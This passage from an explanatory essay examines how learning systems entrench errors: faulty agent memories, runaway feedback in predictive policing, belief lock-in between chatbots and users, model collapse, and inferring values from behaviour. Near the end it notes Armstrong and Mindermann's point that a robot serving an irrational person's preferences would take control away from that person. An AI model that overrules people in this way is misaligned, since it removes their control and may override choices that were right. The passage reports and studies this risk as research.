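An AI agent can also draw faulty lessons from correct solutions. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to visual puzzles and had it keep updating its written lessons. On 33 puzzles that it had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory, its average success rate was 58.5%, but the rate fell to 38.5% after ten passes through the puzzles. On another set of 19 puzzles, it solved all of them when it wrote its lessons from the whole set at once,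 but only about half when it revised them after every puzzle.

The solutions were the same, so the rewriting must have caused the harm. Zhang and colleagues found that models merged lessons from dissimilar tasks and left out the conditions under which a lesson applied. More capable models had the same problem. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory and 80% with it, but fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above its score without memory.

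Agents don't always act on the lessons they are shown, which limits both the harm and the benefit of those lessons. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how changes to agents' memories affected their performance. Replacing stored runs with irrelevant ones usually made the agents much worse. Replacing lessons with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols often made little difference, even for agents that had nothing else in memory. Removing the lessons did hurt those agents, so some of the benefit may come from having a block of advice in the prompt, whatever it contains.

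### How a deleted lesson can return

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an error could persist after the rule that introduced it is deleted. Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen has stored the faulty rule "look for the microwave in the cabinets". Told to heat an egg, it searches six cabinets, finds the microwave on the counter and completes the task. The run is stored as a success. After several such runs, the agent reviews its successes, notices that they all start with the cabinets, and writes a new rule to check the cabinets first. Deleting the original rule before this review would not have prevented the new one, because the runs it shaped would still have been in the store.

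Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. It differs from error propagation in that the agent infers the mistake afresh from its past behaviour, and so can acquire it again after someone has removed the rule. They divide the process into three probabilities:

chance of storing a faulty rule with a faulty ancestor = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the runs under review include one made while the agent could see a faulty rule. If they do, α is the chance that the new rule is also faulty, and η is the chance that a faulty new rule is then stored. If these values were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one review in ten would add a faulty rule after including such a run. Deleting the old rule keeps it out of future runs, but q stays above zero as long as the agent can still draw on the runs made with it. Excluding those runs from the review would bring q to zero, and checking new rules before storing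 them would reduce η.

Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the rule than on those where it didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. This association doesn't establish that the later rules inherited errors, since the agent might have drawn the same wrong conclusions anyway. Also, if the agent retrieved certain rules mainly on hard tasks, those rules would look harmful, and so would later rules for the same tasks. The paper doesn't report how many rules were in each group.

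*When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence that errors last longer once they enter a model's memory. The researchers planted a false statement in each of 144 constructed conversations with two small language models. In some versions the statement reached only the model's memory, in others only the user's next question, and in others both. Its influence generally faded as the conversation went on, but lasted longer when it had entered through memory. Correcting the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, while correcting both the memory and the questions that the error had influenced removed 98.3%. The experiment did not test whether a model would infer the same error again from its past runs.

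### Keeping the runs and discarding the rules

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, in which the agent stores its runs and their outcomes but not lessons drawn from them. For each new task, it retrieves similar runs and either reads them directly or has a model turn them into advice. The advice can describe actions that worked, outline a plan or warn against past mistakes. The software chooses among these options based on what worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for those that require writing advice. The agent discards the advice after each task, so faulty advice can affect later tasks only through the stored run it shaped.

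The researchers compared this design with others on three models and three kinds of task. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed after ten rounds of learning, for two of the models and two kinds of task.

| What the agent stores | Llama-4-Scout, household | Llama-4-Scout, science | Gemma-4, household | Gemma-4, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.3 | 9.4 | 72.7 | 44.2 |
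| Runs | 41.6 | 20.0 | 96.0 | 51.7 |
| Rules | 42.7 | 18.9 | 92.7 | 46.7 |
| Runs and rules | 33.3 | 7.2 | 95.3 | 56.3 |
| Runs, with advice discarded after use | 54.7 | 30.6 | 97.3 | 54.1 |

On the science tasks, storing both runs and rules did worse than no memory for Llama-4-Scout but was the best design for Gemma-4. Both differences are 2.2 percentage points, little more than one of the 60 test tasks, so neither means much alone. Llama-4-Scout showed a larger drop, from 20.0% with runs alone to 7.2% with rules added. Gemma-4 was much better at these tasks to begin with and may have written better rules, though the study didn't test this. Across all nine combinations of model and task, Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for runs alone, 49.3% for runs and rules, and 49.0% for rules alone.

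These designs differ in several ways, so the researchers also compared two versions of Anti-Persistence, one that discarded its advice and one that stored it for later tasks. Storing the advice reduced Llama-4-Scout's success on household tasks from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below its score with no memory. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%. Storing advice clearly did harm, but the cause may have been direct reuse of bad advice rather than error reproduction.

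Discarding every rule also discards the good ones. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without any rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. The correct rules helped far more than the incorrect ones hurt, so a reliable way to tell them apart would be valuable. Wang and colleagues tried having GPT-5.5 screen new rules on a set of shopping tasks. For an agent that stored only rules, screening raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But giving the screened rules to an agent that used Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

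Lee and colleagues keep the lessons but link each one to the run it came from and a summary of that run. They instruct the agent in their system, WikiTrace, to check the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failure. The WikiTrace agent averaged 90.2 across the eight sets of tasks, compared with 87.0 for an agent that had the same lessons without the sources. It also failed fewer of the tasks it had usually solved without memory (4.5% against 6.5%), but cost about 17% more per task to run.

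A link from a lesson to its source helps only if the agent opens the source and finds evidence there against the lesson. In the three simulated environments where Lee and colleagues measured this, the agent opened a past run or its summary in 22% of attempts at easy tasks and 44% of attempts at hard ones. *MemDoctor* (2026) shows how much other evidence can matter for models that remember conversations containing images. The researchers inserted wrong values into memory, and 80% of them remained at the end of the conversation. The wrong values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or image supported the right answer, and by 10 points when one did.

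## When a system's decisions become its next records

An AI agent with a memory learns from runs that its own earlier mistakes have shaped. Something similar can happen with records of the outside world if a system's decisions affect what people write down. In such a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data that it or its successor learns from. The New York bail records had gaps because judges had decided whose behaviour anyone would see. When a system helps to make such decisions, the gaps in its next record depend on what it learned from the last one.

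Researchers have studied such loops most closely in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to choose where to send patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, distinguish two kinds of record. Residents report some incidents, such as burglaries, wherever the police are. Officers discover others on patrol, so a drug deal that nobody reports enters the record only if an officer is there to see it. The software's choice of patrols directly affects only the records of discovered incidents.

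### Patrols that follow the record

Ensign and colleagues represent the crime record as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but the record starts with six incidents in A and four in B, so the urn holds six red balls and four black ones. Each day, a ball is drawn and put back. The city's only patrol officer visits A if the ball is red and B if it is black. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains a ball of that district's colour. Crime in the other district goes unrecorded that day.

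The first discovery has a 60% chance of being in A, which would raise A's share of the record to 7/11. Otherwise the discovery is in B, and A's share falls to 6/11. A's expected share is therefore

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 6.6/11 = 0.6

The same holds for every later discovery, so A's expected share stays at 60% instead of moving towards the correct 50%. The officer is equally likely to find crime on a visit to either district but visits A more often, and so records just enough extra incidents there to preserve the original imbalance.

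The 60% is an average over many possible histories. In any single history, A's share settles at a value that depends heavily on early luck. Ensign and colleagues use a known result that this value follows a beta distribution, here with parameters 6 and 4, which gives a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. B ends up with more patrols than A in about a quarter of histories, and A gets over 80% of patrols in about one in twelve. In each case the police would have a long, stable record that seemed to justify their patrols.

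Starting with more data makes the final share more predictable but no more accurate. With 600 and 400 incidents instead of six and four, the standard deviation of the final share falls to about 1.5 percentage points, so the share almost always stays close to 60%, even though the two districts have equal crime. Choosing the district by coin toss would eventually reveal that they are equal.

### When one district has slightly more crime

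If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend about 52% of their time in B. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the urn model, the officer instead ends up going to B every time. The officer finds crime slightly more often in B, each discovery makes another visit to B more likely, and nothing in the process stops B's share of visits from growing.

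The proof concerns the very long run, and the drift can be extremely slow. In this model, A's count grows roughly as B's count raised to the power 10/11. If both districts start with the same number of incidents, B's count has to grow about 2,000-fold (2¹¹) before it is twice A's. No police department would collect that many records while patrols and crime stayed the same.

The drift is faster where rates differ more. It is also faster where old records expire, because recent patrols then account for more of the remaining records. PredPol, a widely used commercial program, learned from a limited window of past incidents. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They also used estimates of drug use in two Oakland districts, which came to 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Those rates would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first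 district, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending all patrols there.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come from both districts every day. Suppose reported and discovered incidents count equally. The first district's share of patrols, x, then settles where it equals that district's share of new records:

x = (x × d₁ + r₁) ÷ (x × d₁ + r₁ + (1 − x) × d₂ + r₂)

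Here d₁ and d₂ are the rates at which a patrol discovers incidents in each district, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which residents report them. With the Oakland figures for both kinds of incident, x is about 60% instead of the correct 56.7%. For the districts with 10% and 11% crime, B gets about 53.6% instead of 52.4%. Residents' reports thus prevent a complete takeover by one district and leave an error of a few percentage points, provided people in both districts report crime equally readily. PredPol's own algorithm was less stable than the urn, and in Ensign and colleagues' simulations it still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included many residents' reports.

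### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to an incident police discover if they were more likely to be patrolling there. In the simplest version, the department discards some discovered incidents at random. If it sends patrols to a district 90% of the time, it discards 90% of the incidents they discover there.

Suppose an officer spends 600 days in A and 400 in B, and finds crime on 10% of days in each. The raw record has 60 incidents from A and 40 from B. Discarding 60% of A's and 40% of B's leaves 24 from each, matching their equal crime rates. If B's rate were 11%, the officer would find 44 incidents there and keep about 26.4, and the ratio of 24 to 26.4 equals the ratio of the crime rates, 10 to 11.

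This version discards about half the data. The department could instead keep every incident and divide the counts by the probability of a patrol, which is the inverse-propensity weighting used earlier to compare drugs A and B. The 60 incidents from A would count as 60 ÷ 0.6, or 100, and the 40 from B as 40 ÷ 0.4, also 100. Either version changes only the software's input data, so a department could apply it without access to the vendor's code. In simulations with the correction, both the urn and PredPol settled around the correct shares, though PredPol's predictions still varied a good deal from run to run.

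The correction accounts for where officers go but not for what they do there. If they stop more people per hour in A, they will discover a larger share of its crimes, and the weighted record will still exaggerate A's crime rate. The correction also requires some patrols in every district, because a district that officers never visit has no discoveries to weight.

Ensign and colleagues assume that both discoveries and reports reflect the true crime rate. They concede that reporting varies by area and type of crime, which might make their correction fail. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that isolates this problem. The data consisted only of crimes that victims reported, with no patrols and no feedback loop. The software still predicted too few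 hot spots in districts where victims rarely went to the police.

### Evidence from real patrols

Los Angeles police tested predictive software in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers got a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether that day's boxes came from the algorithm or from a police analyst, and the officers were not told which. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on analyst days and found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested.

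Arrests inside the boxes were roughly twice as high on days when the algorithm chose them as on days when analysts did, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% on the algorithm's days and 14.9% on the analysts' days. Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly on the algorithm's days. Two of the three researchers were co-founders and directors of PredPol, which gave them a financial interest in the result.

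The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not immediately change who was arrested, but weak evidence about feedback loops. The algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which police mostly learn about from victims, so arrests did not feed into its predictions. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use. The analysts also worked from police information, and comparing them with the algorithm cannot reveal a bias that both had. Brantingham and colleagues suggest that pessimism may be warranted if the software learns from arrests or from crimes that officers have discretion over.

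Later field evidence suggests that the direction of the feedback depends on the kind of crime. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of over a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added burglaries to the crimes behind its daytime predictions, which moved some of the boxes. The software kept calculating the old boxes without sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had been told to patrol with similar boxes they never saw.

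Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes. If a model learns from records of those crimes, the records will show fewer of them where it sends officers, and it will tend to send the next patrol elsewhere. This loop limits itself, but it can also make a dangerous place look safe, much as intensive care made asthma look harmless. Jabri also found suggestive evidence that patrols increased recorded traffic incidents. A model that learned from those would send officers back to the same places, as in the urn.

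Racial disparities in arrests widened for serious violent crime, because arrests of white people fell, and for traffic incidents, seemingly because arrests of Black people rose. The Los Angeles trial found no such effect, but it compared two ways of choosing boxes, whereas Jabri compared patrolled boxes with unpatrolled ones.

The news organisation The Markup (2021) analysed PredPol predictions for 38 jurisdictions. In at least 84% of them, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions had a larger proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. This disparity does not establish a feedback loop, since the software might have copied an existing imbalance without increasing it. In the 11 jurisdictions that supplied arrest records, The Markup found that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not a prediction was active at the time. If predictions there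 did not lead to more arrests, they could not have started a loop through arrests.

Feedback can continue even after a city stops using prediction software. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with PredPol and with traditional hot-spot maps, which mark where past crimes cluster. PredPol was on average the most accurate method in 87.5% of their scenarios and the most even-handed between Black and white neighbourhoods in 62.5%. But in every scenario its patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods relative to crime. The same happened in 75% of scenarios for hot-spot maps based on recent crimes and 37.5% for maps based on a longer history. So even where PredPol was fairer over the 300 days, it could become less fair than the maps later.

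The direction of the racial bias in Baltimore depended on which crime records PredPol was trained on. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it was trained on aggravated assaults, but towards white ones in most scenarios when it was trained on all recorded crime. The shifts were also less steady than in the urn model, because real crime moved around the city and sometimes drew patrols away from where they had concentrated.

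None of this work documents a city in which patrols became increasingly concentrated in one district while crime stayed the same. The opportunity to look for such a case among standalone prediction products may have passed. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 and standalone products have largely disappeared, though broader police software now includes similar functions. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) reports a workshop participant's view that "data-driven policing" remains popular. Whether such software is prone to runaway feedback will depend on how much of its data comes from incidents that officers discover themselves.

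### Counting the same opinion twice

People's beliefs can form a loop too, since language models learn from what people write and people learn from language models. A woman who believes that a certain herbal tea cures insomnia might mention this to a chatbot. If the developer trains the next version on her conversation and many like it, that version may recommend the tea to her. She may take this as a second opinion, although nobody has tested the tea, and recommend it more confidently online, where a later model could learn from her again. Developers also train models on users' approval of earlier answers, and those answers may have influenced what users approve of.

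In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this process could lead to lock-in, where a belief or value is dominant and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. In their mathematical model, many people and one AI model estimate an unknown number. Each makes a new measurement every round, which is right on average but contains a random error. Their confidence in an estimate is its precision, the reciprocal of its variance, and each measurement increases that precision by the same amount.

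Each person then combines these measurements with the AI model's current estimate, weighting that estimate by its stated confidence multiplied by a trust value λ₂. The AI model does the same with every person's estimate, using a trust value λ₁. A trust value of 1 means accepting the stated confidence in full, and 0.1 means reducing it to a tenth. The people do not talk to one another.

This would be a sensible way to combine opinions if they were independent. But the AI model's estimate already includes each person's earlier view, and each person's view already includes the AI model's. Both sides count the same measurements again in every round as if they were new. With N participants in total, including the AI model, the result depends on whether this repetition grows or fades. The dividing line is

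(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

Suppose N = 101, which means 100 people and one AI model, and both trust values are 0.1. If the AI model has 100 units of unjustified confidence, each person adopts a tenth of it, or 10 units. The AI model then adopts a tenth of each person's 10 units, which adds up to 100 units again across the 100 people. The left-hand side is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly at the threshold. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs still reach the truth in this case, though in their simulations the participants became overconfident on the way.

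If both trust values rise to 0.11, 100 units grow to 121 after one exchange and about 670 after ten. If both fall to 0.09, 100 units shrink to 81 after one exchange and about 12 after ten. Above the threshold, repetition multiplies confidence, whereas each new measurement only adds to it, so the random errors in the early measurements come to outweigh everything learned later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's estimates then have zero probability of settling on the true value.

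### What the theorem does and does not establish

The theorem counts any estimate that isn't exactly right as false, and it doesn't specify the size of the error. In this model people's errors are independent and right on average, so a hundred people who lock in their early measurements might all be very close to the truth. Lock-in would do more harm if the early evidence was misleading and better evidence came later. If parents and chatbots had spent thirty years confirming each other's belief that infants should sleep on their fronts, the studies that contradicted it would have had to overcome far more confidence. The mathematical model does not include this case, because its evidence is equally good throughout.

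The result depends even more on the assumption that an AI model's trust in each person stays the same as the number of people grows. Qiu and colleagues consider the condition for lock-in fairly weak, and under this assumption lock-in seems almost impossible to avoid when there are many users. If ten million people each give an AI model a trust of 0.1, the model need only give each of them a trust of more than one in a million. But if the model averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, its trust in each person, λ₁, would be 1 ÷ (N − 1). The condition would then reduce to λ₂ > 1, where λ₂ is each person's trust in the model, so lock-in would occur only if people gave the model's opinion more weight than its stated confidence called for. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger. There is no obvious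 way to measure either trust value for a real chatbot.

Qiu and colleagues note two forces that the model leaves out. People check facts, and AI models can acquire some abilities without relying on human opinion, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. Under the model's equations, a steady supply of extra evidence would not be enough to prevent lock-in, because participants already receive new measurements in every round and repeated opinions still come to outweigh them. To prevent it, fact-checking would have to lower people's trust in unsupported answers or lead them to ask whether the AI model's opinion is independent of their own. Someone who knew that the chatbot had learned about the tea from people who already liked it would have little reason to count its recommendation as further evidence.

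Separating the two is harder with chatbots than in policing. A police department knows how often it sent patrols to each district, so it can adjust for that when it interprets what they found. A chatbot's developer can't make a similar adjustment because it doesn't know what a user would have believed without the chatbot.

### A simulated crowd and a year of chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with differing opinions on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. It also played an authority that these people believed to be an expert. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinion and issued a combined statement, and the simulated people revised their views according to how much they had been instructed to trust the authority.

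Opinions converged on all four questions tested. Each group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale where 0 and 1 were opposite positions. One question was whether people should remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring sooner. Opinions on it began in two opposing clusters, averaging close to 0.5, and finished around 0.9.

That result does not follow from the theorem. Repeatedly averaging those opinions should produce agreement near 0.5, so something else must have pushed the group to one side. GPT-4.1-Nano may have been biased that way, since it wrote every statement on both sides of the exchange. The simulated people also had no source of evidence other than the authority. Qiu and colleagues accept that later simulations should give them another source, because lock-in implies that people fail to respond to new evidence.

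For real conversations, they used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 chats from some 167,000 users of a website that gave access to OpenAI's models for a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups towards the trunk. Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest group that contains two concepts picked at random. If the tree has a million concepts and two random ones typically share a group of 1,000, diversity is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

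Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell in both groups. They do not know why the two groups differed, but they suggest that people may learn to use a versatile tool in more varied ways, which would counteract lock-in.

In a second test, the researchers examined the trend around the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Public tastes and current events usually change gradually, so a sudden bend on one of those dates could be evidence that the new version caused it. On the main measure of diversity, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could examine. For the last GPT-3.5 Turbo version, other measures gave mostly insignificant results, one of them in the opposite direction. The researchers then followed the most active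 1% of users, allowing for differences between individuals. Diversity was lower on all six measures after new versions arrived, but only two of the drops were statistically significant, and the drop on the main measure was not.

Even a clear bend would not show that the new version had learned users' beliefs and fed them back. People might change what they ask about because the new version is better at some tasks or refuses different requests. OpenAI may not have trained on these particular chats, so the study needs the site's users to resemble other ChatGPT users, and they may not. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why diversity dropped. They recommend randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users.

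The measure also tracks what people discuss rather than what they conclude. A thousand users who all asked about abortion would score low on diversity even if they disagreed completely. The measure would also fail to detect users who accepted whatever the chatbot answered, as long as they asked about different subjects. The chat logs therefore offer some evidence that people's topics narrowed, but very little that anyone became locked into a false belief.

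### Models trained on other models' text

A feedback loop can also run from one model to the next without changing what people believe. People are publishing more text written by AI, and developers collect some of it as training data for new models. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that errors and biases could build up over successive generations of models, and that developers still find it difficult to detect and filter out AI-written text. Researchers call the loss of quality from training on such text "model collapse".

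Rare material is lost first. Suppose one text in a hundred contains an unusual but correct answer, and a model learns that proportion perfectly. If it then writes 100 texts for its successor, the chance that none of them contains the answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, in which case a successor trained only on those texts cannot recover it. Generating text at a low temperature makes the loss more likely, because the model then produces its most common answers even more often. The few pre-1992 nursing articles that mentioned infants' sleeping position are the sort of source that could be lost this way.

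Most early experiments on model collapse replaced all or a large part of the human text with the previous model's output. Later work found that developers could largely avoid the decline by keeping the original data and adding the new text to it. In the example, the text with the correct answer would then remain available to every generation, though as a shrinking share of the total. Kolt and colleagues say only that training on large amounts of AI-generated data can degrade models "in some circumstances", and note that such data was central to developing reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1.

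Keeping the original data preserves both what people knew before AI-generated text became common and the errors they shared. A model trained in 2040 on everything written before 2020 would still need newer evidence to correct those errors.

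## Telling a mistake from a value in the record

A system has to recognise an error before it can correct it, and the people in the record often saw nothing wrong with what they did. A family that turns off the heating in an empty flat may have forgotten that pipes freeze, or they may know the risk and prefer to save the money. The heating bill is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the choice was a mistake or a preference.

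### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring someone's goal from their actions, whereas reinforcement learning searches for actions that achieve a known goal. If it worked, a system could learn from the record what people wanted and then pursue it better than they did.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by two unknowns. The reward function R scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and so contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. Together they produce the behaviour π:

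p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, π. For any reward function R, some planner would produce the same behaviour, so watching people can't rule out any goal. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already covers an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

Suppose the record shows three decisions about a flat that stands empty in winter.

| Decision | What the family did | Money saved |
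|---|---|---|
| Heat the flat or turn the heating off | Turned it off | £60 |
| Insulate the pipes or leave them bare | Left them bare | £90 |
| Insure the flat or not | Did not insure it | £150 |

Perhaps the family wants to save money and is perfect at it. Turning the heating off scores 60, leaving it on scores 0, and they pick the higher score every time. Or perhaps they want to spend as much as possible and are perfectly bad at it. Turning the heating off then scores −60, leaving it on scores 0, and they pick the lower score every time. Both explanations fit all three decisions and make the same prediction about every future one. In symbols,

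(−p)(−R) = p(R)

where −p is a planner that treats every goal as its opposite.

Most people would believe a third explanation, that the family wants an undamaged flat at a modest cost and underrates the danger of a burst pipe. The choice of explanation matters once an AI system has to look after the flat. The system would turn the heating off if the family wanted to save money, run it at full power if they wanted to spend it, and set it to five degrees if they underrated the danger.

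Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. The spenders' program is the savers' program with two minus signs added, so the two are almost equally simple. An even simpler explanation, that the family wanted to do exactly what it did, needs little more than a list of its actions. The believable explanation is longer because it must specify which risks the family underrates and by how much. A system that chose the shortest program could therefore find no mistakes in the record.

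Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the believable explanation is longer, and they support this with examples of how intricate human biases are. In one experiment, an irrelevant number affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so their result applies to languages that can express operations such as adding a minus sign briefly.

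People judge one another's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable, and that they can't have learned all of these by observation. The researchers call these normative assumptions, and an AI system would need some too.

### Psychology, regrets and later corrections

The simplest assumption is that people pursue their goals but make random mistakes. The option they choose most often is then probably the one they want. But if most doctors overlook the same hairline fracture, a system that makes this assumption will infer that they meant to leave it untreated.

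Other researchers build particular biases into their models and estimate the bias and the preference together. One bias is giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Suppose someone values a sum of money at its amount divided by (1 + the delay in days). Offered £10 today or £15 tomorrow, they take the £10, because £15 tomorrow is worth only 7.5 to them. If both payments come 30 days later, the £10 is worth 0.32 (10 ÷ 31) and the £15 is worth 0.47 (15 ÷ 32), so they prefer the £15. A system that models this bias can detect the reversal and treat the choice to wait for the £15 as the real preference. But the formula does not identify which choice was the mistake. Someone who plans a month of evening study and then goes dancing may be weak-willed, or may have made a plan that was too strict.

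People disagree about whether a recorded choice reflects a mistake or a value. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A system that adopted its developers' idea of rationality could mistake another culture's values for errors.

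Knowing how someone reached a decision helps to tell their mistakes from their values. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he is betting as if his were stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. Anyone who could follow her reasoning could tell which, if they correctly understood what each step referred to.

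Written reasons can also help tell a mistake from a value in a historical record. Spock gave the risk of choking as his reason for recommending that infants sleep on their fronts, so he evidently wanted them to live and was mistaken only about the means. But written reasons can be excuses, and sceptics argue that this is true of the analogies officials used to justify the war in Vietnam.

Stated regret is also good evidence. If the family says "we should have left the heating on", they probably didn't want a burst pipe. This inference assumes only that people usually mean the regrets they express, which hardly anyone would dispute. Without that assumption, a defender of the spending theory could claim the family is lying, since speech is also behaviour.

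Regret doesn't reliably identify mistakes, because people regret bad luck as well as bad judgement. Suppose a pipe bursts in one unheated winter out of 1,000 and the damage costs £5,000. Heating the flat at £60 a winter would cost £60,000 for every burst it prevented. A family whose pipe burst might bitterly regret leaving the flat unheated, even though the decision was sensible. People also don't regret harm they never noticed or didn't mind causing.

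Later corrections can reveal mistakes that people never noticed they had made. When a journal retracts a study or a court overturns a ruling, the record contains the old decision, the new one and usually the reason for the change. Using corrections to identify mistakes works well when the earlier and later generations wanted the same thing, such as fewer infant deaths. If the later generation also changed its view of whose interests count, calling the change a correction assumes that the later view is better.

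A system can also go wrong by finding too many mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. If the robot had misread a value as an error, it would overrule someone who was right.

### The case for inherited practice

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the politician Edmund Burke argued that each person's own stock of reason is small, so people do better to draw on the "general bank and capital of nations and of ages". The economist Friedrich Hayek later proposed that useful rules spread because groups that happened to follow them prospered, while other groups copied them or died out. A rule could therefore contain knowledge that none of its followers could explain.

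In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter cassava, a root crop containing compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but not the long-term poisoning, which takes years to appear and is hard to trace to food. A woman who skipped the slow steps would save hours of work and see nothing go wrong. After the Portuguese took cassava from South America to Africa without these methods, chronic cyanide poisoning became a health problem there, and still is in some places.

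An AI system trained on outcomes could make the same mistake. If it had only six months of health records, it would find that the two-day wait made no difference and recommend dropping it. The women could not explain the chemistry behind the wait, but their practice reflected far more years of experience than the data did.

For a practice to improve this way, people must be able to see who is doing well and be free to copy them, but they don't need to know the cause. This fails when the harm is too rare to notice. Suppose putting infants to sleep on their fronts causes 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000. A village with 20 births a year would have one extra death about every 33 years, too few for anyone to learn which families to copy. Harm can also go unnoticed when many people recover anyway, which is part of why doctors bled patients for some two thousand years.

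The argument is weakest when the harm falls on people who have no power to change the practice. Planters could see which of their neighbours were getting rich, and copied them. The enslaved workers could see the harm but had no say. So a plantation could become more efficient over generations while treating people worse. The age of a practice is therefore better evidence that it served the people who controlled it than that it was right.

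### When consensus was wrong

Slavery existed in many societies for thousands of years, and Aristotle argued that some people were slaves by nature. The consensus accepting slavery left out enslaved people, who resisted and ran away wherever they could but wrote few of the surviving books. A model that learned morality from the most common opinion in an eighteenth-century library would have learned mostly from people who accepted slavery.

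The philosopher William MacAskill uses this history in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to warn of value lock-in, in which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. He draws on historians who think abolition might not have happened without a particular campaign. Others think economic change would have ended slavery anyway. MacAskill fears advanced AI could make values far more durable than any law or church has, because people could build systems that pursue fixed goals indefinitely. He therefore wants societies to stay open to moral argument and experiment.

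Present values probably contain serious errors too. The philosopher Evan Williams argued in 2015 that almost every past society did terrible things without realising it, and that there are many ways to go wrong. A society with a 90% chance of being right about each of ten independent moral questions has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being right about all ten. These figures are invented, and moral questions are seldom independent, but the example shows why a society that is justifiably confident about each issue should not be as confident that it is right about all of them.

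In the formal lock-in model, people and AI systems reinforce each other's opinions. Fixed values would be a problem even without this reinforcement. If developers had trained a system on the best moral opinion of 1700 and never revised it, the system could have gone on defending slavery without anyone becoming more confident that slavery was right.

### ProgressGym

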